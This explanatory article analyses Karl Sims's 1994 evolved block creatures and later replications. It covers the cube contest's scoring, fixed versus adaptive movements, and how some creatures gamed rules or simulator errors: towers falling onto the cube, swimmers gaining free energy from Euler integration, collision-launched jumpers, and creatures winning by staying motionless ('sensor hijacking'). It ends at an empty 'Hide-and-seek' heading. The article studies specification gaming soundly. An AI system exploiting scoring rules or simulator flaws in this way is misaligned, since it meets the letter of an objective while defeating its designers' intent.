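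Footage from the time could provide stronger evidence. A clip of a tower toppling onto a cube would show that the strategy had evolved, while a clip of one toppling on empty ground would only confirm what Sims and his co-authors later reported about the walkers. Sims does not specify which runs the outtakes in his blooper reel came from. He also links to an episode of *Scientific American Frontiers* in which the actor Alan Alda discusses the project. The episode dates from 5 October 1994, according to TCM's *Life's Big Questions*, three months after the papers appeared.

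## Strategies that emerged and which of them count as exploits

Falling was one of several ways to reach the cube. Some creatures extended an arm onto it, others crawled like inchworms or rolled, and a few walked on leg-like limbs. In most runs a rival species was evolving too, so creatures evolved to push, pin and block each other or take the cube away. Sims wrote that the most interesting results often came when both species had found a way to the cube and then evolved strategies to counter each other.

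### Four runs over 100 generations

Sims plotted the fitness of each species' best creature, on the scale from 0 to 2, for four two-species runs of 100 generations each. Some species took many generations to reach the cube at all, while others had a fairly successful strategy within the first 10 or 20.

In one of the four runs, one species succeeded fairly quickly and the other never evolved an effective way to counter it. The species in the other three runs interacted more. Sims described his runs in general similarly. In some, the lead switched between the species many times, and in others, one species stayed ahead and the other challenged it only briefly.

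The one-sided run is a little surprising because a beaten species can still evolve towards narrower defeats, as Miconi and Channon pointed out in *The N-Strikes-Out Algorithm*. But narrower defeats don't necessarily bring it closer to winning. Suppose the successful creatures cover the cube with an arm. Their rivals can improve by creeping up to the arm, but then need a completely different movement, such as prising the arm away, and there may be no small mutation that provides it. This is only one possible explanation, because Sims did not say what the successful species did. The graph also stops at generation 100, and a longer run might have produced a counter-strategy.

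A curve on these graphs can stay flat while both species are improving, because their scores against each other stay the same if they improve at the same rate. The two curves also need not mirror each other. Each species competes against a champion that the other has already produced, so the two best scores come from different contests and can both be above 1.0.

Reynolds could measure progress more directly because he knew the best way to play his simplified game of tag. *Competition, Coevolution and the Game of Tag* describes a run in which he matched the optimal player against the evolving population. The optimal player scored 93% at first but about 60% after about 22,000 individuals, so the population had become better at tag. Sims had no optimal player to test against, because nobody knew the best body and movements for the cube contest.

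He presented the four plotted runs as examples and did not say how many others there were or how he chose these. So the one failure among them does not mean that a quarter of all runs ended that way.

### Counters that lasted and counters that did not

Some counter-strategies took advantage of a specific weakness, and a minor adaptation stopped them within a few generations. Others defeated the original strategy permanently, and the species that had used it had to evolve a new counter to regain the lead.

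Sims did not give an example of each, but suppose a creature reaches for the cube with a long, light arm and its rival knocks the arm aside. A mutation that makes the arm a little heavier may be enough for the creature to win again. If the rival instead drags the cube away before the arm lands, extra weight doesn't help, and the creature needs a longer reach, a faster movement or some way of following the cube.

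In Sims's film, according to Complexity Explorer's transcript of the narration, creatures first evolved to tumble towards the cube, then one evolved to block its opponent, and later one climbed over the obstacle. Climbing seems to be a new strategy rather than a minor adjustment to tumbling, but the narration doesn't give the number of generations between these steps.

*Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (2017) credits the contest with showing graphically how arms races between coevolving species can lead to complex bodies and behaviour. Whether the runs were arms races depends on the definition. Miconi and Channon require newer individuals to consistently outperform their ancestors. Frequent changes of lead do not establish this, because strategies can also cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. For example, covering the cube might beat reaching for it, carrying it off might beat covering it, and a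 quick reach might beat a slow carrier. Each new winner would look like an advance, but the species would eventually return to an earlier strategy.

One way to check whether a run is only cycling through the same strategies is to save champions throughout the run and have later ones compete against earlier ones of the other species. Miconi and Channon did this in their re-creation, using champions from every tenth generation of a 500-generation run, which reduced the number of contests from 250,000 to 2,500. Sims did not report such a test. He said that some counters defeated a strategy for good, which suggests that his runs did more than cycle, but he did not explain how he established that a defeat was permanent.

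### The creatures Sims described

Sims watched many simulations and collected the best creatures. He published a dozen pictures to show the diversity of their strategies and described the behaviour in ten of them. Reynolds admitted choosing the pictures for his own paper in a "biased, subjective process" and said that a random sample would have been more representative but less interesting. Sims did not discuss this problem, but his selection also does not show how common each strategy was.

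Three of the creatures interfered with their opponents directly. A large one nudged the cube aside, then pinned down its smaller opponent. Another pushed its opponent away from the cube. An arm-like creature jabbed at its opponent before curling around the cube, which drove the opponent back and brought the creature's own body closer.

A crab-like creature walked well but went straight past the cube and over its opponent. The film's narrator joked that it seemed to prefer beating up its opponent. A simpler explanation is that it kept walking straight ahead, since the opponent starts directly behind the cube.

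This can still win if the crab drives its opponent far enough back. If the crab ends 3 units beyond the cube and its opponent is 4 units away, the crab wins by 1.14 to 0.86. But if the opponent avoids the crab and takes hold of the cube, finishing 0.5 units from the centre, the crab scores only 0.29. According to the narration, the crab seemed simply to walk away when it faced one arm-like opponent.

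A two-armed creature covered the cube so that its rival could get no closer than the outside of the covering arm. Suppose the cube is one unit wide and the arm is half a unit thick. The creature's surface is then 0.5 units from the cube's centre and the rival's is at least 1 unit away, so the creature wins by at least 1.33 to 0.67. If the arm also touches the far side of the cube, the extra credit for surrounding it widens the margin.

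The other creatures moved the cube. Three two-armed creatures batted it to the side with one arm and caught it with the other. An arm-like creature pushed it aside and followed it using photosensors. If an opponent moved the cube in a different direction, this creature groped towards its new position. A larger creature took hold of the cube and walked away with it.

### The play-offs

Sims then had the best creatures compete against each other. He says the creatures in his film came from many independent simulations, so the play-offs gave many of them opponents unlike any they had evolved against. Batting and catching the cube seemed to be the most successful strategy. One of the creatures that used it won overall because it could whisk the cube aside very quickly.

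The creature that moved the cube out of reach and the arm that followed the cube by light were nearly tied. The film appears to show these two in the final, where the arm reaches for the cube but cannot quite get to it. The arm could find the cube wherever it went, but this did not help enough if the other creature had already moved the cube away.

The creature that walked away with the cube beat some opponents by a large margin, but it was slow to reach the cube and tended to lose to faster ones. Which creature counts as best may therefore depend on how the scores are combined. For example, if this creature finished half of its contests holding the cube with its opponent 6 units away, it would score 1.85 in each. If a faster opponent finished the other half holding the cube and left it 2 units away, it would score 0.4 in each, for an overall average of about 1.12. A creature that won every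 contest by 1.1 to 0.9 would have a lower average but twice as many wins.

Sims did not publish the play-off scores or say whether he ranked the creatures by average score, number of wins or something else. He also started a few evolutions from existing creatures so that they could adapt to a new type of opponent, but he did not report the results.

### Sorting the strategies

Whether a strategy counts as an exploit depends partly on whether Sims meant the score to reward it, whether he objected to it, and whether it needed an error in the simulated physics. The table covers the first two criteria.

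| Behaviour | Did Sims mean to reward it? | Did he object? | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing, jabbing or pinning the rival | Yes, by giving points for keeping it away | No | Intended strategy |
| Covering the cube | Yes, by giving points for keeping the rival away and for surrounding the cube | No | Intended strategy |
| Batting the cube aside or carrying it off | Probably, as a form of control, though he did not mention it when explaining the formula | No | Welcome strategy |
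| Following the cube by light | Yes, he put a light in the cube for creatures to sense | No | Intended strategy |
| Walking past the cube | No | He called it blind, but not a cheat | Failure, unless it drives the rival away |
| Falling onto the cube using only stored height | No | Yes | Rule exploit |
| Repeating a fixed movement | No, but the fixed starting position makes it effective | No, though he was interested in creatures that adapt | Borderline |

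None of these behaviours seems to need an error in the physics, since real blocks with motors at their joints could also push, pin and cover things. A physics error could still have made one of them more effective. The most likely candidate is the winner's fast swipe, because simulated collisions are often least accurate at high speed.

The program usually calculated the motion between 30 and 150 times per simulated second, which made large errors less likely. At 30 calculations per second, the tip of an arm moving at 6 units per second travels 0.2 units between calculations, so it would not jump through a cube one unit wide. A creature could still have gained a small amount of energy from an error, but Sims did not report this in the contest, and Lehman and colleagues say the physics errors they describe occurred in his swimming runs.

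The table relies on Sims's reaction after the event, and he might have accepted a strategy he had not wanted because it made a good picture. This matters most for batting the cube aside and carrying it off, since he did not mention either when he explained the scoring rule. However, he did say that the winner should be the creature with the most control over the cube. A creature that takes the cube and keeps it from its rival clearly has control, so it would be odd to call this gaming the score.

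Falling onto the cube is therefore the only behaviour in the table that is clearly an exploit.

### Fixed movements

Sims wrote that most creatures behaved in much the same way whatever their opponents did. This is the most common case and the hardest to classify. Only a few creatures adapted, by reaching towards the cube wherever it moved.

Such a movement can succeed because the starting arrangement never changes. If an oscillator swings an arm through the same arc each time, the arm meets the cube at the same point unless the opponent gets in the way. Evolution can adjust the arm's length, angle and timing to suit that one position, so the creature never has to detect where the cube is.

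Speed makes sensing even less useful. If a creature swipes the cube away in one second, an opponent that needs two seconds to reach the cube cannot affect the swipe. This may help explain why the creature that moved the cube aside fastest won the play-offs, although Sims did not say whether it used its sensors.

A fixed movement can look like a response to the opponent. If the champion in an all-versus-best run always knocks the cube to the left, its challengers can evolve a well-timed reach to the left without sensing anything. They would seem to chase the cube, but would still reach left if the next champion knocked it to the right. Testing creatures against unfamiliar opponents, as Sims did in the play-offs, helps to show whether they are responding or repeating a fixed movement.

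Having sensors in its network does not prove that a creature steers towards the cube. Sims published the network of a creature that tumbles forward on two arm-like limbs. The network contains contact sensors and photosensors but no oscillators, so the rhythm of the tumbling probably comes from sensor readings that change as the body turns. The creature may need its photosensors to keep tumbling, whether or not they also help it steer towards the cube.

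The limits of Sims's system probably do not explain why creatures relied on fixed movements. In separate runs he selected creatures for following a light, and the film shows them tracking it while a person moves it around. Lessin, Fussell and Miikkulainen (2013), in *Open-Ended Behavioral Complexity for Evolved Virtual Creatures*, judged these followers to be the most behaviourally complex creatures Sims demonstrated, counting up to perhaps four distinct behaviours in a follower and one in each of his walkers, swimmers and jumpers. Creatures could therefore evolve to use their photosensors when the task required it, but the cube contest often did not require it.

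Reynolds's game of tag suggests what happens when the starting positions vary. Early in one run, vehicles that drove straight ahead without reacting to the pursuer spread through the population, because this was sometimes enough to escape. Later vehicles did better by going straight if the pursuer was behind them and turning at random otherwise. This strategy needs only one piece of information about the opponent's position. The comparison with Sims's creatures is loose, because a short piece of code could make a vehicle react to its opponent, while a block creature also needs a body that can act on what it senses.

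One could call fixed movements an exploit because Sims gave the creatures sensors for the cube and the opponent, and a creature that ignores those sensors can win only because of how the contest starts. It would fail if he moved the cube. But Sims deliberately kept the starting arrangement consistent and did not ask for a creature that could find a cube anywhere, and a creature that swipes the cube from its usual place does gain control of it. Falling onto the cube also depended on the starting conditions, but Sims considered it a poor solution and tried to stop it.

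"Overspecialized" describes these creatures more accurately. Miconi and Channon use the term over-specialisation for a solution that adapts too closely to its current competition and then loses to a simple strategy that poses a different problem. A fixed swipe fits this description if it works well against similar opponents and fails as soon as one moves the cube first.

Sims suggested that a species may have adapted over generations more easily than an individual creature could adapt during a contest. A species that faces one champion at a time can change its fixed movement whenever the champion changes. He conjectured that runs with many species would favour adaptive individuals more strongly, because each creature would have to defeat more strategies.

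Averaging fitness over several opponents might favor creatures that follow the cube over those that make a fixed swipe. Suppose a fixed swipe scores 1.6 against an opponent that leaves the cube alone, but only 0.4 against one that moves it left and 0.4 against one that moves it right. A creature that follows the cube scores 1.2 against all three. If the first opponent is the only one, the swipe has the higher fitness. If fitness is the average over all three, the follower has the higher fitness, 1.2 to 0.8.

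The play-offs give this idea only limited support. Against a varied group of opponents, the arm that followed the cube came very close to winning but lost to a faster creature. A fast enough swipe might therefore beat many different opponents by reaching the cube before they can move it. The play-offs also only compared finished creatures and did not breed new ones from the results.

Varying the starting positions, as Reynolds did, would also favour sensing. Sims reported no runs with more than two species or with the cube in different places, so he could not tell whether the fixed start or the small number of species did more to discourage adaptive behaviour. Later experimenters studied how opponents affect what evolves.

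## Simulator errors exploited in the swimming and jumping runs

Some of the creatures that Sims evolved to swim or jump gained speed or height from errors in the simulated physics. These are the clearest simulator exploits in his work. None of the contest strategies seems to need such an error.

In 1994 Sims warned only in general terms, and in the same words in both papers, that any bug that lets energy leak into the simulation, and even round-off error, "will inevitably be discovered and exploited by the evolving creatures". Round-off error is the small inaccuracy that comes from storing numbers to a limited number of digits. Sims added that letting creatures find such errors can be a lazy and often amusing way to debug a physics program, though not necessarily the most practical. The phrase "often amusing" suggests that he had watched this happen.

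Lehman and colleagues describe swimmers that reached unrealistic speeds by quickly twitching small body parts, because the program's method of calculating motion gave them free energy. They also describe jumpers that knocked the corners of two of their own blocks together, which triggered an error in the collision code and threw them into the air. Neither method would have worked in an accurate simulation, unlike the walkers' method of falling over to gain speed.

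### How Euler integration creates energy

A physics program uses the forces on a body to find its acceleration, then works out where the body will be a moment later. Programmers call this second stage integration. Sims at first used Euler's method, the simplest way to do it, which treats velocity and acceleration as constant during a short step of time, dt. If a block has position x, velocity v and acceleration a, then after one step:

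new x = x + v dt

new v = v + a dt

In reality v and a change during the step, so the answer is slightly wrong. A block bouncing back and forth on a spring shows what the error does. The spring pulls the block towards x = 0 with an acceleration of −w²x, where a larger w means a faster vibration. For each unit of mass, the energy of the motion and the energy stored in the spring add up to:

E = ½(v² + w²x²)

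On a real frictionless spring, E never changes. Under Euler's method, the energy after one step is:

new E = ½[(v − w²x dt)² + w²(x + v dt)²]

When the brackets are multiplied out, the terms containing xv cancel, which leaves:

new E = E × (1 + (w dt)²)

The block therefore gains energy at every step, wherever it is in its swing. For example, if w is 1, dt is 0.1 and the block starts from rest at x = 1, its velocity after one step is −0.1. But it is still at x = 1, because its velocity was zero at the start of the step. The block now has kinetic energy and the spring has lost none of its stored energy, so the total rises from 0.5 to 0.505, a gain of 1%.

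The gains compound, so after 100 steps the block has about 2.7 times the energy it started with. The table compares slower and faster vibrations, each over 100 steps of the same length.

| w dt | Energy gained per step | Energy after 100 steps, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01% | 1.01 times |
| 0.05 | 0.25% | 1.28 times |
| 0.1 | 1% | 2.70 times |
| 0.2 | 4% | 50.5 times |

A vibration twice as fast gains four times as much energy per step. This fits Lehman and colleagues' description of a method that worked well for typical motion but accumulated errors when creatures moved faster.

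### Why swimmers twitched small parts

A swimmer gains energy overall only if the error adds energy faster than water resistance removes it. Adding a drag of −cv to a block's acceleration changes the growth factor to roughly 1 − c dt + (w dt)². If drag removes about 1% of the energy per step, a vibration with w dt = 0.05 has less than half its original energy after 100 steps, while one with w dt = 0.2 has about 19 times its original energy. Slow paddling would therefore look normal even though a fast enough twitch would keep gaining energy.

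Small parts are easier to twitch quickly. The springs Sims placed at each joint's limits could have made a part vibrate much like the block in the example. If a block shrinks by half in every dimension, its mass falls to an eighth, and on an equally stiff spring it gains eight times as much energy per step. Sims's limit on muscle strength may also have helped, because a tiny block attached to a large one could have a muscle suited to the large one. Lehman and colleagues did not explain why the twitching parts were small. The springs and muscle limits come from the published version of the program, and the twitching creatures may have evolved in a different version.

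The creature still has to use the energy to move forward, which it can do by pushing harder against the water. Sims turned off gravity for the swimming runs and simulated water as a force resisting each exposed surface as it moved. He measured how far the creature's centre of mass travelled and gave extra weight to its speed near the end of the test, so that a creature could not win with a single initial push. This weighting did not discourage twitching and may even have favoured it, because an energy leak that compounds would be greatest near the end.

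### The engine Sims published

By the time of the 1994 papers, Sims was using the Runge–Kutta–Fehlberg method. A Runge–Kutta method calculates the acceleration at several points within a step and combines the results so that most of the error cancels. In the spring example with w dt = 0.1, a standard fourth-order Runge–Kutta step changes the energy by about one part in 72 million, compared with one part in 100 for Euler's method. Fehlberg's version has a similarly small error, and makes an extra calculation to estimate the error in each step so the program can shorten the step when the error is too large.

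Shorter steps alone might not have been enough. If a part vibrated five times per second without drag, Euler's method at 30 steps per simulated second, the low end of the published program's usual range, would more than double the part's energy at every step. Even at 150 steps, the high end, the energy would grow more than 600-fold in one simulated second. Real muscles and joints would complicate these figures, but the figures show why changing the method matters more than making the steps five times shorter.

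The twitching swimmers probably came from runs that predate the published experiments. Lehman and colleagues say that Sims's simulator "first used" Euler's method, and that the creatures evolved many other ways of moving after he fixed the errors. Both 1994 papers describe only the later integration method. Changing the integrator may have been the fix, but Lehman and colleagues do not say so, and Sims could have had other reasons to change it.

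If this reading is right, the swimmers in the SIGGRAPH paper evolved after the leak was gone. Sims described most of them as simple paddlers and tail-waggers, and said others used flippers or swam like snakes. All of these movements would also work in real water, so nothing in his descriptions suggests free energy.

An odd movement is not necessarily an exploit, though. Sims described walkers that waved an appendage in the air and rocked forward, and Complexity Explorer's transcript mentions land creatures with only two parts. A real object can rock forward like this if its base grips the ground and slips at the right moments. Rerunning a suspicious movement with much shorter time steps is one way to check it. A movement that depended on the error would weaken as the steps became shorter, while a physically possible one would change little. In the spring example, halving the step reduces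 the energy growth from 2.7 times to about 1.65 times over the same period.

### How a collision can launch a creature

The jumping exploit needed only one collision that produced an impossible leap, because Sims could score jumpers on the greatest height reached by their lowest part. He also suggested using the average height of that part during the test, but a creature thrown high into the air would do well on that measure too.

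Two parts of one creature should not be able to lift it by hitting each other. The forces between them are equal and opposite, so they cannot move the creature's centre of mass unless something outside the body pushes back. A collision error could lift the creature either by applying unbalanced forces or by driving the two parts apart so hard that one pushed against the ground. Lehman and colleagues did not say which happened.

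Sims's published program handled collisions in two ways. At high speeds it applied an impulse, an instantaneous change in velocity. At low speeds it let the blocks overlap slightly and pushed them apart with a spring force. Such a spring can create energy if the program checks for contact too rarely. Suppose a block moving at speed v reaches a surface just after a check. By the next check, no force has slowed it and it is v dt inside the surface. The spring then pushes it out as if the block had done work to compress it. If w now describes the contact spring, the block leaves with up to 1 + (w dt)² times its original energy, the same factor as in the Euler example, so its energy can double when w dt is 1.

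Sims limited this effect in the published program by going back and shortening the last step whenever blocks had sunk too far into each other. When two blocks shared a joint, the program also cut the smaller block's shape halfway back from the joint, so the block could swing freely until its far end made contact.

Corners are a difficult case for collision code. When the middle of one face presses against another, it is usually clear which way to separate the blocks. At a corner, several faces are about equally close, and a program that chooses the wrong one may push the blocks in the wrong direction or much too hard. This could explain why the jumpers had to hit their corners together "in a certain way", but the record of the bug is not detailed enough to confirm it. It is also unclear when Sims fixed the bug, because the 1994 papers describe only one version of the collision code.

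The same kind of fault appeared in later work by Nick Cheney and his colleagues, who evolved soft robots made of small cells. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells, which it treated as more stable. The robots evolved to have only a few cells. With the longer time steps, their lowest cells could sink into the ground between collision checks, and the simulator then pushed them back up with a corrective force. This force added energy, which the robots used to vibrate quickly across the ground.

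Lehman and colleagues report that the team fixed the problem by increasing damping on contact with the ground, raising the minimum size of a robot and changing how the time step was calculated. Adjusting the step according to the body's design had a weakness, because a mutation that removed cells made the simulation less accurate, and selection could favour it for that reason. Sims's program instead adjusted its steps according to estimated errors and measured overlaps, which would have made it harder for a creature to get a long step while moving violently.

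### Earlier accounts of the self-striking creatures

The story of creatures hitting themselves was circulating long before 2018. In December 1997, Witham told a mailing list that creatures had gained momentum by "clacking two parts together", and that this was how Sims had found the bug. He did not say how he knew or which runs he meant. His message listed swimming, travelling on land, jumping and the contest, so the exploit could have come from any of them.

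Hayles's essay gave a slightly different version, in which creatures in "some runs" grew appendages like paddles and moved by hitting themselves with them, because of a bug in how the program conserved momentum. She cited no source for these creatures, although she followed the story with Sims's printed warning. She may have heard the story from Nicholas Gessler, who had obtained the videotape from Sims and whom she credited with many of the essay's ideas.

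In all three accounts, creatures gained an advantage by hitting themselves, so the story is unlikely to be a late invention. Witham and Hayles described one bug involving momentum, whereas Lehman and colleagues described two, one that gave swimmers free energy and one that threw jumpers into the air. Hayles's paddles sound like swimming equipment, so she may have combined the two stories. It is also possible that she described a third exploit, since a creature could use a collision error to travel as well as to jump. Lehman and colleagues' 2018 account is the best guide to which runs were involved because Sims was a co-author.

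### Whether it happened in the cube contest

No known account describes a creature using a simulator error in the cube contest, but it is plausible that one did. The contest paper describes the same integration and collision-handling methods as the SIGGRAPH paper, and a contest involved more kinds of contact than a jump, because two creatures could hit each other and the cube as well as themselves and the ground. A creature that could use a collision error to launch itself might have reached the cube before its opponent, which would have raised its score.

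Sims had probably fixed the Euler error before the contest runs he published, and he may also have fixed the corner collisions by then. If the contest used the same physics engine, it would have had those fixes, along with any errors he had not yet found. The engines may not have been identical, because Sims said he had used "a different version" of the system for the single-task runs. But his two descriptions of the physics match so closely that he probably used much of the same code. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies* records that later programmers rebuilt the system with other engines, so a bug in one of their versions would not show that his had the same bug.

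The warning printed in the contest paper also does little to show that Sims had seen such an exploit in the contest. In it, he still refers to "optimizing for creatures that can move", even though he had just distinguished competition from optimization, so he may have written the passage for the SIGGRAPH paper and reused it.

Sims gave zero fitness to the slowest simulations, which may have removed some exploits by accident, since violent twitching and deep overlaps slowed the computation. This would not have stopped an exploit that was quick to compute.

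Sims's blooper reel is the most promising place to look for a simulator error exploited in the cube contest, but his description of it could apply equally to a tall creature falling over or to one thrown into the air by a collision error. A clip of a creature launching itself at a cube would be strong evidence of an exploit if its muscles clearly could not have supplied the energy.

Sims also discussed the creatures, including those that competed, in MIT CSAIL Alliances' *Karl Sims Podcast Export 1*. He said that interesting behaviours had emerged but mentioned no bugs or cheating. Since he also left out the swimming and jumping exploits, which he had helped to document, his silence is almost no evidence that the contest was free of exploits. Lehman and colleagues' account is more informative because it directly discusses errors in his simulator, both of which they report in the single-task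 runs.

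## Later experiments with competing creatures

*Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* (Taylor and Massey, 2001) described a rebuilt version of Sims's system in which exploits soon returned. Taylor and Massey evolved only swimmers and crawlers, tested each creature alone, and left contests between creatures to future work.

They worked at MathEngine, a company that sold a physics engine, and used version 1.1 of its software instead of writing their own. They built their creatures from rounded cylinders because the software could check these for collisions faster than blocks. A typical run had 300 creatures and lasted 50 to 100 generations, and each test lasted 10 to 50 simulated seconds. Many of the swimmers moved like snakes, and others kicked or turned like corkscrews.

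Some swimmers pushed off once and then drifted to a halt. In the early generations, when most creatures barely moved, one push was enough for a high score. These creatures then spread, and the population often got stuck because no easy mutation turned a single push into a repeated stroke. Sims had given extra weight to speed near the end of the swimming test to prevent this. Taylor and Massey tried a similar score and found that it helped, but one-push swimmers still took over fairly often.

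Other creatures started folded up and then unfolded in one direction, which moved their centre of mass without swimming or crawling. Both tricks exploited the rules. As one remedy, Taylor and Massey tried measuring the body part that moved least, so that a creature would gain nothing if it left a part behind. They concluded that whatever score they chose, creatures often seemed able to do well on it without behaving as hoped.

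The engine usually calculated the motion 20 times per simulated second, compared with 30 to 150 times in Sims's program. Some creatures moved so violently that errors built up until their body parts flew off in random directions. Taylor and Massey limited the forces at the joints, but this did not always work, so they also stopped the test if a creature triggered too many of the engine's warnings or reached an implausible speed. They did not report that any creature had scored well by exploding, but one could have if the flying parts had carried its centre of mass far enough before the program stopped the test.

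Thomas Ray used the same engine but chose the parents by eye. He cared more about how the creatures looked than about realistic physics, and he deliberately picked some whose parts flew apart and came back together. The other project treated this fault as a failure.

### The cube contest rebuilt

Thomas Miconi and Alastair Channon, then at the University of Birmingham, also started with creatures that moved across the ground alone. In *A virtual creatures model for studies in artificial evolution*, they reported 15 runs with 500 creatures each. Each test lasted 100 simulated seconds, but the program ignored the first eighth, so a creature gained nothing by falling over at the start.

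This precaution deals with stiff towers, which could stay standing through Sims's relaxation. Because the muscles work during the first 12.5 seconds, a tower that can tip itself over will probably have fallen before scoring starts. A tower that fell later would still gain some distance, but a creature that kept crawling for the remaining 87.5 seconds could easily gain more. All but one of the 15 runs produced an interesting way of moving.

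They then built the cube contest. In his doctoral thesis, *The Road to Everywhere*, Miconi (2007) described the result as, to his knowledge, the first complete replication of Sims's work. The contest went through several versions.

| Account | Where the program measured each creature's distance from | Score | Length of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures* | Centre of the root block | Difference between the two distances | 500 generations |
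| *The N-Strikes-Out Algorithm* | Centre of the nearest block | Difference divided by the sum, as in Sims's formula | 150,000 contests |
| *The Road to Everywhere* | Centre of the nearest block | Difference between the two distances | About 100,000 contests |

All three versions had two species, and the last two had 100 creatures in each. The creatures had only hinge joints, and their networks used simpler neurons than Sims's, with no ready-made oscillators, so a creature had to evolve a loop of connections before it could move rhythmically. Contests in the thesis lasted 150 simulated seconds instead of Sims's eight. None of the three accounts mentions Sims's extra credit for touching the far side of the cube. The experiments replicate the task and its main rules, but they differ too much from Sims's program to show how often a given behaviour would have evolved in it.

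Several of Sims's strategies evolved again in later experiments. One creature enclosed the cube between two arms, and bumps on the arms locked its grip against the opponent. A massive creature pinned the cube down with its weight while a two-armed rival tried to wrestle it away. Another pushed its opponent off the cube when the opponent had reached it first. Since these strategies evolved with different neurons and a different physics engine, they probably result more from the task than from anything peculiar to Sims's program.

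Miconi and Channon did not describe creatures falling onto the cube. They started creatures behind a plane sloping at 45 degrees so that height would give no unfair advantage. By the earlier calculation, that angle is just shallow enough to cancel the gain from a simple fall. The plane may have been less necessary in the version that measured from the root block, because a tower with its root block at the foot gains almost nothing by falling, although one with its root block at the top still gains.

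Miconi also saw a use for falling. Early in a run, hardly any creature can move properly, but some still end up closer to the cube than others, "if only by falling down". These differences let selection favor some creatures over others before walking evolves. A precaution that removed every benefit of falling might therefore also slow progress early in a run.

Some later creatures also relied on fixed movements, as earlier ones had. One knocked the cube away with a constantly rotating arm. Another, made of only three blocks, wriggled up to the cube and then dragged it backwards with the same motion.

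Other creatures responded to the cube, and the evidence is better than for most of Sims's creatures. Miconi described a creature that crawled past the cube and turned around it, cutting off its opponent. One of the creature's sensors steered it by changing its body shape according to the cube's position. When Miconi disabled parts of its network, the creature slowed down or went off course. The longer contests may have made sensing more useful, because a creature had time to follow a cube that its opponent had moved.

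Simulator exploits seem to have been rare or absent in Miconi and Channon's experiments. Miconi wrote that after they had found suitable settings for their physics engine, they saw no "troublesome" case of creatures exploiting unrealistic physics. The settings for the locomotion runs may explain this. The engine calculated motion 100 times per simulated second, and at each step it tried to correct about 1.5% of any error in a joint's position (an error-correction setting of 0.015). Gentle corrections are less likely than sudden ones to throw a body into the air. But Miconi and Channon relied largely on watching the creatures, so they could have missed an exploit that added only a little speed.

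### Winning by staying still

The first version of the contest in *The N-Strikes-Out Algorithm* had a different problem, which Miconi and Channon called "sensor hijacking". A creature might crawl well, but a connection from one of its sensors made the crawling break down if its opponent wasn't in the expected place. Opponents could therefore win by staying motionless or falling on one side.

Such a win is possible because the score depends on how far each creature is from the cube relative to its opponent. If both start 4 units from the cube, and one lies still while the other strays to 6 units away, the motionless creature wins by 1.2 to 0.8 under Sims's formula, although neither has touched the cube.

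Winning by staying motionless and confusing the opponent is a rule exploit, because the winner satisfies the scoring rule without doing anything to control the cube. Miconi and Channon saw this happen, so it is better documented than the toppling towers in Sims's contest. The motionless creatures tended to do well only against the current champion, which weakens the argument that confusing an opponent is a fair tactic, much like blocking its path.

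All-versus-best pairing made the damage worse, because a creature that exploited the current champion's weakness could become the next champion of its own species. Miconi and Channon wrote that this disrupted both populations and forced evolution to start over.

They then removed one type of sensor and made selection harsher, cutting the share of each species that survived each generation from half to a fifth, as in Sims's runs. Sensor hijacking became much less of a problem, but they changed several things at once, so it isn't clear which change helped most. Harsher selection may have protected Sims's contest from the same problem.

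Miconi and Channon also tried their own method, 2-strikes-out. Two creatures of the same species each compete against the same member of the other species, and the one with the lower score gets a strike. A creature with two strikes is replaced. Over its life, a creature can meet several opponents instead of one champion per generation, so a trick that works against only one of them is less valuable.

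They compared 2-strikes-out with Sims's method by running each 12 times. After every 6,000 contests, they took the current champions from all the runs and matched those evolved by one method against those evolved by the other, in 288 contests. With the lenient selection, 2-strikes-out won by a wide margin. With the harsher selection, Sims's method produced good creatures much faster, but 2-strikes-out eventually caught up. Progress was steadier under 2-strikes-out, whereas under Sims's method a species' whole design often changed within a few generations.

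Of these contests, this one came closest to testing Sims's conjecture that having more species would favour creatures that adapt to their opponents. The opponents varied, but there were still only two species. The comparison was also based on wins, not on how often creatures responded to an opponent's movements, so it does not settle the conjecture.

### Good champions that disappeared

Miconi distinguished local progress (doing better against current opponents), historical progress (against all the opponents met so far), and global progress (against every possible opponent). Selection in Sims's scheme rewards only local progress, so a creature that beats the current champion is not necessarily better than its ancestors.

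In one of the 500-generation runs, one species had a champion at around generation 110 that could beat all 50 champions sampled from the other species, including those from later generations. By about generation 120, its successors were losing. Miconi and Channon concluded that a new creature had replaced it by getting slightly closer to the cube against the other species' current champion. The other species then evolved a counter to this specialist, though the older champion could have beaten the creatures that used that counter.

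They also tested champions against creatures from other populations, including those from a separate run. Two later champions of the same species beat almost all of the 150 opponents. The champion from generation 110 beat far fewer, despite its perfect record in its own run. Creatures that dominate one run may therefore depend on weaknesses shared by their opponents in that run, which is a reason to be cautious about any strategy that did well in only one of Sims's runs.

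These papers and the thesis chapter on the cube contest don't report how many runs produced an exploit, and neither does any known replication of the contest.

### Fights without a cube

Other experiments kept only part of the contest. In *Neuroevolution of Feedback Control for Object Manipulation by 3D Agents*, Stanton and Channon had creatures guide a cube through their surroundings. Miconi removed the cube and had creatures fight each other directly.

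Miconi found one earlier attempt to evolve physical combat in three dimensions, by O'Kelly and Hsiao, in which the first creature to touch its opponent's root block won. He pointed out that a creature could make itself nearly invincible by shielding that block. O'Kelly and Hsiao also rewarded both creatures for finishing close together, so a creature that stood still got the same reward as the one that approached it. Miconi saw these loopholes in the rules but did not report that any creature had used them.

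Realistic physics would have given creatures in his own version nothing to gain by attacking, because two equally hard blocks suffer the same damage when they collide. The program therefore damaged only the block that had contributed less to the collision. To identify that block, it paused the simulation, let each block move forward alone for one step and measured how much further it sank into the other.

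The score used Sims's formula but replaced the rival's distance from the cube with damage inflicted, and the creature's own distance with damage suffered. A single light tap therefore earns the maximum score of 2 if the opponent never hits back. In principle, this rewards touching the opponent once and then avoiding it, but the fighters Miconi described stayed close and kept striking.

He dropped the sloping plane and made both creatures immune from damage for the first tenth of the fight. The immunity gave them time to settle and discouraged them from simply falling on their opponents. A common strategy was to anchor one end of the body to the ground while a rotating arm at the other end swept the body round in a circle, hitting anything in reach.

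The fighters barely used the sensors that detected their opponents. Miconi explained that they started so close together that they had little reason to track each other. This supports the view that fixed movements in Sims's contest came partly from the starting arrangement.

### Hide-and-seek

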